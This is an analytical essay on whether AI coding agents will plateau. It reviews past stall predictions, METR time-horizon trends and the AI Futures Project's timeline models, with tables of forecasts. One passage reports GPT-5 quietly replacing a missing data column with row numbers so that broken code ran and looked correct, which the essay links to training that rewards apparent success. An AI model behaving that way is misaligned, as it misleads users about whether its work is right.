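In his 2022 essay, Marcus argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that AI was perhaps already approaching diminishing returns. He cited studies in which larger models improved little, if at all, in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also pointed out that predicting words more accurately was not the same as understanding. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice, and it wrote that the person drinks it and dies. Marcus expected reliable AI to need a combination of neural networks and symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules as ordinary programs do.

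A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the time horizon of leading models rose from four minutes to 12 hours over the next three years. That much progress is hard to reconcile with a wall in deep learning as a whole. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to METR's May 2026 results, Marcus says his earlier essay was about the limits of pure scaling. He calls Anthropic's Claude Code a real advance and credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters and verification.

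He was right that developers would need more than larger models, since reinforcement learning and programs that check the output both contributed to progress. But reinforcement learning also trains neural networks, so it supports his case for symbolic methods less clearly than code interpreters do. His concern about reliability has held up better, because agents still fail unpredictably on tasks that look easy.

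More predictions came in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved less on its predecessor than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Some employees thought it might not be reliably better at coding. A month later, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a research conference that the field had reached "peak data" and that pretraining in its existing form would end. By the time Communications of the ACM interviewed Marcus, several people in the field seemed to agree that language models had reached diminishing returns.

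These reports described a real problem. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the company's pretraining loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Public text is also finite. But OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model two months before the reports, and progress then sped up. Sutskever named agents, synthetic data and more computation while answering as possible successors to pretraining, and did not predict a general stall. Even the narrower claim about pretraining now looks premature, since OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply again in 2026.

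GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 because they had expected a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the forum LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes with the previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes, set by xAI's Grok 4. The 80% horizon had risen only from 20 minutes to 25. One commenter saw this as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress whose fastest curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025.

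Whether progress looked slow with GPT-5 depended on which earlier model it was compared with. Its improvement over Grok 4, released only a month earlier, corresponds to a doubling of the horizon every three months, while its improvement over o3, released in April, corresponds to a doubling every six and a half months. Across several models, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by August, so he took the lack of a large jump as evidence against the fastest forecasts, but not as a sign of a plateau.

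Greenblatt's reading was the most accurate. The commenter was also right about the end of 2025, when the best measured 80% horizon was far below four hours, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours only a few months later. People who took GPT-5 as the start of a plateau were proved wrong even sooner. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, identifies the models of November 2025 as the first to which its author could leave writing code.

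In January 2026, Jamie Twiss, who runs Carrington Labs, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that coding assistants had reached a plateau in 2025 and were now getting worse. He gave several models a program that failed because it referred to a column missing from its data, and asked them to return only corrected code. GPT-4 gave a useful answer in all ten trials. GPT-5 used each row's number instead of the missing value, so the program ran without errors but produced meaningless results. Twiss suspected that developers had trained newer models on users' reactions, which rewarded code that seemed to work.

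This is a serious failure, because a user may not discover the wrong result for a long time. It also fits later evidence that training can reward a convincing result over a correct one. But one faulty program with an impossible request cannot show that coding ability declined overall. Developers' reports from about the same time suggested that it was improving. In Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, a formerly sceptical engineer estimates that Claude Code cut a week's task to two days, and most of the more than 300 developers Newport surveyed that winter gave similar accounts.

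Complaints about declining quality can also have causes outside the model. In September 2025, Anthropic traced one wave of complaints to three bugs in the systems that run Claude. Users had noticed a real decline, but it wasn't caused by a limit on what models could learn.

Forecasters who expected continued progress made large errors too. In January 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, and a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours. METR's estimate for the leading model had already reached 16 hours by May. Other forecasters predicted too much progress. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and Marcus used this prediction in 2022 to show how often AI researchers had promised too much.

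### Which cases resemble coding agents

Each historical case corresponds to a possible limit on coding agents, but none matches closely.

| Historical case | Corresponding limit on coding agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed | Long tasks cost more than customers will pay | The price of a given AI ability has been falling quickly |
| Clock speed | Single models stop improving, so companies run more of them | Nobody has found a physical limit on a model's coding ability |
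| Speech recognition | The present training methods reach their limit | Developers have far more money to look for replacements |
| Self-driving cars | Rare errors prevent unattended use | Agents can test software and correct it before release |
| Transistor density | Progress continues only while inputs grow | AI's inputs have grown too fast to continue for decades |

Speech recognition seems the closest match for the progress of AI coding so far. Gains from pretraining weakened after GPT-4, and another method supplied most of the progress until pretraining improved again. Speech researchers waited about a decade for a replacement method, while developers of coding agents had one almost immediately, though the next one may not come as quickly.

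Self-driving cars are a better guide to work where a mistake does serious harm and is hard to undo, such as changing a live payment system without supervision. The comparison suggests that dependable use will come years after an impressive demonstration. It applies less to work that an agent can test in a copy of the system, because the agent can fail there many times without harming anyone.

Marcus compares people who extrapolate AI trends to someone who sees a baby double in weight and predicts it will eventually weigh a trillion pounds. The comparison is persuasive because everyone knows roughly how much adults weigh. Forecasters have no such record of coding agents that stopped improving, so they know the doubling must end but not at what level.

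The choice of cases can also determine the conclusion. Airliner speed and transistor density are familiar examples because the first stalled and the second didn't. A list of four stalls and one long success therefore can't show how often technologies stall. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose technologies that had grown as steadily as coding agents for a similar time, without knowing what happened next, and then count how many stalled. The collection of 62 technologies comes closer, but it still over-represents those that lasted long enough for someone to keep records.

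Hindsight also affects which measure people choose. Air travel became cheaper and safer after airliners stopped getting faster, and chips gained transistors after their clocks stopped speeding up. Similarly, METR's 50% horizon might keep doubling while coding agents improve little at choosing good designs. People could later cite the same period as an example of either a plateau or continued growth.

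The failed predictions of an AI stall show that weak returns from one method are not enough to predict a general slowdown, but that doesn't mean the next prediction will be wrong. A trend ends only once, so if someone predicts its end every year and it lasts ten years, nine of the ten predictions will be wrong. The four waves of predictions were also about the same technology over four years, so they aren't four independent tests.

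A stall can be much easier to predict from what limits a technology than from its growth curve. In 2001, Intel's Patrick Gelsinger calculated that if existing trends continued, processors would produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005. Clock speeds were still rising fast then, but they stalled close to that date because manufacturers could not remove so much heat.

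## How forecasters weigh the possible limits

The date a forecaster arrives at depends heavily on how they combine these limits. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has published the most detailed forecast of this kind. In December 2025, one of its two main forecasters expected AI to take over a leading company's coding in 2030, and the other expected this in 2032. By November 2026, they and their colleagues expected AI to reach a harder milestone, replacing even the best human AI researchers, during 2027. Other forecasters also moved to earlier dates, but by less. Forecasters disagree mainly about how much AI already speeds up research and how soon a shortage of computing power will limit that speedup.

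### How the AI Futures model treats each limit

The group's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with this AI and no human researchers would do better than one with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains how the group estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive:

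1. The forecaster chooses a time horizon long enough for an Automated Coder.
2. The model extrapolates METR's trend to find how much effective compute that horizon requires.
3. It projects the growth of a leading company's chips and staff, which may slow as chip production, investment, recruitment or energy runs short.
4. It calculates how quickly people and AI together will find better methods, given the chips available for experiments.
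5. The milestone arrives when effective compute reaches the required level. Many runs with different plausible values give a range of dates.

The group's previous model, from April 2025, had left out some of these limits. With Lifland's median values, it predicted a superhuman coder, a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, in January 2027. The new model predicted December 2031. The group attributed the five-year difference to four changes:

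| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Revised estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Diminishing returns to research, and less help from early AI | 2 years |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need chips as well as researchers | 1 year |

The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled research effort, methods would improve twice as fast forever. Correcting this mistake accounted for part of the two-year change.

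The model treats the other limits less directly. It assumes that training data improve in proportion to methods, so a data shortage has no separate effect. Reliability matters because the group sets the required horizon at 80% success, but the model doesn't estimate when agents will reach 99%. A forecaster who thinks agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks can allow for this only by requiring a longer horizon.

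### Whether any time horizon is long enough

Nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wondered whether it would need an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite horizon would be enough. An agent might complete enormous tasks that a program can grade and still fail at the parts of an engineer's job that can't be graded automatically.

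A fairly short time horizon might also be enough for large projects. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), a METR researcher argued that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can split a month's work on an online shop into parts such as the checkout and the stock list, but they can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test. If all long projects divide this well, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. The researcher doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

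The choice of required horizon matters less if horizons grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project expects such growth because it thinks AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling can never achieve. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (the 10% is only illustrative). Infinitely many doublings would then take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The next table compares the two kinds of growth, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 71 minutes.

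| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 7.1 | 29 months | 21 months |
| One working year | 10.7 | 43 months | 27 months |
| Three working years | 12.3 | 49 months | 29 months |
| 100 working years | 17.4 | 69 months | 34 months |

Raising the requirement from one month to 100 years delays the milestone by more than three years if doubling is steady, but by only about one year if growth accelerates.

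When Kokotajlo switched his model to exponential growth in December 2025, its date for an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034, a shift as large as all the changes in the previous table combined. With exponential growth and a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent trend, the model gave 2030.

The best evidence for accelerating growth comes from tasks on which agents can check their own work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt explains that an agent able to notice and fix all its mistakes would have an unlimited horizon, because it could keep going. He had agents write tests and use them to improve their programs. On two large software projects, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He tentatively estimated a 50% horizon of between a month and several years for easily checked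 tasks that need few new ideas.

This is weaker evidence about software work in general. Greenblatt expected the 90% horizon on the same tasks to still be only hours or days at the end of 2026. METR's broader trend has also sped up since 2024, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo doubted that this was the start of faster-than-exponential growth. Other benchmarks had sped up too, and he thought a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause.

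### A forecast based on uplift

In August 2026, the group began to favour a method that doesn't need a required horizon. It extrapolates the uplift that programmers at AI companies get from AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method tracks uplift minus one and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. The waiting time is

$$T = D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

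where D is the doubling time, U₀ is the present uplift and U_AC is the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months.

Starting from August 2026, uplift would reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028, then pass 20 in May. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

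| Assumption | Doublings | Waiting time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32 instead of 20 | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 10 months instead of 5 | 4.25 | 42 months | early 2030 |
| First doubling takes 5 months, and each later one 1.5 times as long as the last | 4.25 | 47 months | July 2030 |

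A slowdown that doubled the doubling time would therefore delay the Automated Coder by 21 months. A gradual slowdown could delay it even longer, although progress would look normal during the first doubling. The formula has no terms for compute, data or error rates, so it can't predict either kind of slowdown. The forecaster has to allow for both when choosing the doubling time.

The present uplift is uncertain too. Kokotajlo treated the lowest figure from METR's follow-up study of developers, 1.04, as something like a minimum, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. The uplift reported in staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model raised the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought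 the gain was growing more slowly. If employees always exaggerate the gain from AI by the same factor, the surveys overstate present uplift but still give the right doubling time.

The group's full model allows the doubling time to shorten as agents take over more kinds of coding. A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo found that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs to all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

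### Adjustments made outside the model

The forecasters adjust the model's dates. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data shortages and possible undiscovered errors in the model. He had made a similar adjustment to the April 2025 forecast, and the group later found errors in that model. In August 2026 he still lengthened his forecast for both reasons, though he thought the newer model was less likely to contain simple mistakes.

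Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. One of his concerns was that agents' technical skill might improve faster than their grasp of what is true and what people want from them. Uplift might then grow more slowly, even if agents kept getting better at writing code.

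These were the group's final forecasts for an Automated Coder in August 2026. They assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically possible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

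The last column shows how much weight each forecaster gave to a long plateau. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would take more than 44 years to arrive, while Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about three and a half years. A forecaster may therefore see a substantial chance that progress stalls, which the median date alone would not show.

### How the dates moved in a year

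The original *AI 2027* date depended largely on how quickly agents would master long tasks. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at almost everything else. According to FutureSearch (2026), the scenario's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, closer to those of a more cautious forecasting company. In early 2026, they began moving their dates earlier again.

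| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | New model with stronger diminishing returns |
| Spring 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | 2027, for a Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, for a Superhuman AI Researcher | METR's study of Anthropic |

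The first three rows are for Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the spring revision. The group switched to METR's newer task suite and added results for Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone would bring the milestone about six months closer if growth were exponential.

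The largest revision came in November. After METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its historical pace. This matches METR's central estimates that Anthropic's pace had risen 1.9-fold and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, or about 0.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

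All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. They based the new date on several calculations:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
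| Extending uplift as employees report it | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to choose promising directions and experiments and to learn from the results. The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent because they rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic. The February date is especially fragile because it comes from runs that the group had considered very unlikely three months earlier. If METR's estimate is too high, those are the wrong runs to keep.

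The forecasters looked for reasons why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so the revised model may have the same fault. The original failed to predict a rapid acceleration, and the revised one could fail to predict a slowdown caused by something it doesn't represent.

### Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project

**Greenblatt** started from much lower probabilities. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, he gave about a 6% chance that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027. His main argument was that this would require progress far faster than existing trends. METR's trend at the time implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, but METR measured a model at 16 hours in May 2026.

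He revised his forecast before then. In the spring of 2026, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Several models had done better than he expected, and he thought a large increase in training compute would speed up progress during 2026. Three of his reasons for caution correspond to limits on coding agents:

- Agents' judgment was improving much more slowly than their general ability to complete tasks, perhaps because it depended on pretraining.
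- On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, their time horizons were a half to a third of those on METR's tasks.
- Growth in compute would probably start to slow within about three years, as chip production or investment reached its limits.

Greenblatt still underestimated the effect of AI on research. He had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

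In January, the METR researcher who writes for Planned Obsolescence forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. About a month later, after Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the researcher raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. At METR's current doubling time, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 80 hours by December, much closer to the second forecast. But the researcher kept the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%, because research also needs creativity and judgment.

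Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. METR's report changed his view only slightly, because AI companies had already described a similar acceleration and he had believed them.

**Rob Wiblin**, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, takes a possible slowdown more seriously. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), he called fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but saw a real chance that getting to general AI would take until the mid-2030s. He recorded this in July, before METR's study.

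Wiblin argues that the supply of chips will limit how fast AI companies can add compute. The computing power available for AI has roughly tripled each year, but manufacturers are adding only about 20% a year to the machines that print chips. AI companies can increase their computing power faster than that while they take a larger share of chips from phones, games and ordinary computers. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge fraction of all chips by 2030, after which companies could no longer increase training compute as quickly.

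He also doubts that practice on automatically graded tasks will necessarily teach agents to run a business or direct research. In the experiments he reviewed, agents were improving at such work but still failing. He could not tell whether the gap between their performance on this work and on well-defined tasks was growing or shrinking.

Epoch AI's GATE model uses the human brain to estimate the compute needed for general AI, and it accounts for AI's help with research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were about right for two benchmarks and fairly close for two more, but 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity test. Many people who explained their cybersecurity forecasts had not extrapolated the existing trend. This supports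 using trends to forecast a year ahead, but it is weak evidence about limits that may appear several years later.

### The limits side by side

The next table compares the three most detailed sets of assumptions. The last column gives the size of each effect where a forecaster has estimated it or where it follows from simple arithmetic.

| Limit | AI Futures Project | Greenblatt | Wiblin | Effect on the date |
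|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Growth slows, and experiments compete for chips | Growth starts to slow within about three years | Chip supply slows growth by about 2030 | About 2 years in the December 2025 model |
| Data | Improves along with methods, though Lifland allows for shortages | Judgment may depend on pretraining or practice in the same field | Practice on checkable tasks may not carry over | Part of Lifland's extra 1.5 years |
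| Reliability | Agents will eventually handle tasks of any length | Repairing errors already allows very long tasks if checking is easy | Replacing staff takes several doublings beyond 50% success | 5 years between Kokotajlo's exponential and faster-than-exponential forecasts |
| Real-world transfer | A longer required horizon, or uplift measured at work | Horizons on company tasks are a half to a third as long | Messy work lags behind by an unknown amount | 4 to 6 months for Greenblatt's gap |

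None of these forecasters treats any one limit as a permanent ceiling. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would cause the shortest delay in the table, though the delay would grow if the gap kept widening, as Naam argues. Scarce compute could slow progress for longer, but some of these forecasters expect this only after several more years of rapid growth.

### Disagreements about evidence

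Better measurements could settle some of the disagreement, most clearly over the present uplift. When Anthropic published its employees' average estimate of 4 in April 2026, Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.55 by Redwood Research's stricter test, which also counts meetings and thinking. Redwood Research says that if the figure were 4, Greenblatt's median forecast for an Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years.

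People also disagree about which evidence counts. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in the spring. A critic quoted in a discussion at Second Thoughts objected that the earlier figure came mostly from benchmarks and data centre construction, while uplift, or how much AI speeds up research, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Someone replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue shows that customers value the agents, but it doesn't measure uplift.

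Anthropic's redactions kept METR's study from settling this dispute. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

### Disagreements about models

Even if everyone agreed on the uplift, they could still disagree about its effect on progress. Greenblatt assumes that the speed of research depends on both labour and the chips available for experiments. He also assumes that better methods produce two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the other third. If the supply of chips follows its usual trend, the overall pace relative to normal is

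$$\text{pace} = \frac{2}{3}L^{a} + \frac{1}{3}$$

where L is the factor by which AI speeds up labour. The exponent a describes how much faster workers help when chips are limited. If a were 1, research would speed up as much as labour does, and if it were 0, faster workers would make no difference. Greenblatt's best guess is 0.55, but he considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. A fourfold labour speedup would then make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 2.1.

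Forecasters and companies differ widely on how much faster labour must become to double the pace. The last column of the next table shows the exponent each answer implies under Greenblatt's formula.

| Estimate | Labour speedup needed to double the pace | Implied exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5.3 times | 0.55 |
| AI Futures model, according to Greenblatt | about 8 times | 0.44 |
| Anthropic in April 2026, taking its survey result literally | about 40 times | 0.25 |

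Wiblin says completely replacing human researchers with AI might only double the pace of research or might increase it 10- or 20-fold, depending on how scarce chips are. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that such a replacement would initially speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

METR's findings fit more than one of these assumptions. If AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, Greenblatt's exponent implies that labour is about 3.7 times as fast, close to the fourfold speedup he said would radically shorten his forecast. But Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive, and if that were literally true, the exponent would be only about 0.29.

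The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI made labour another ten times faster and chips grew as before, the pace would reach about 5 times the historical rate with the higher exponent, but only 3 times with the lower one. To find out which exponent is right, companies would have to measure how much research speeds up when the same researchers and agents get more chips.
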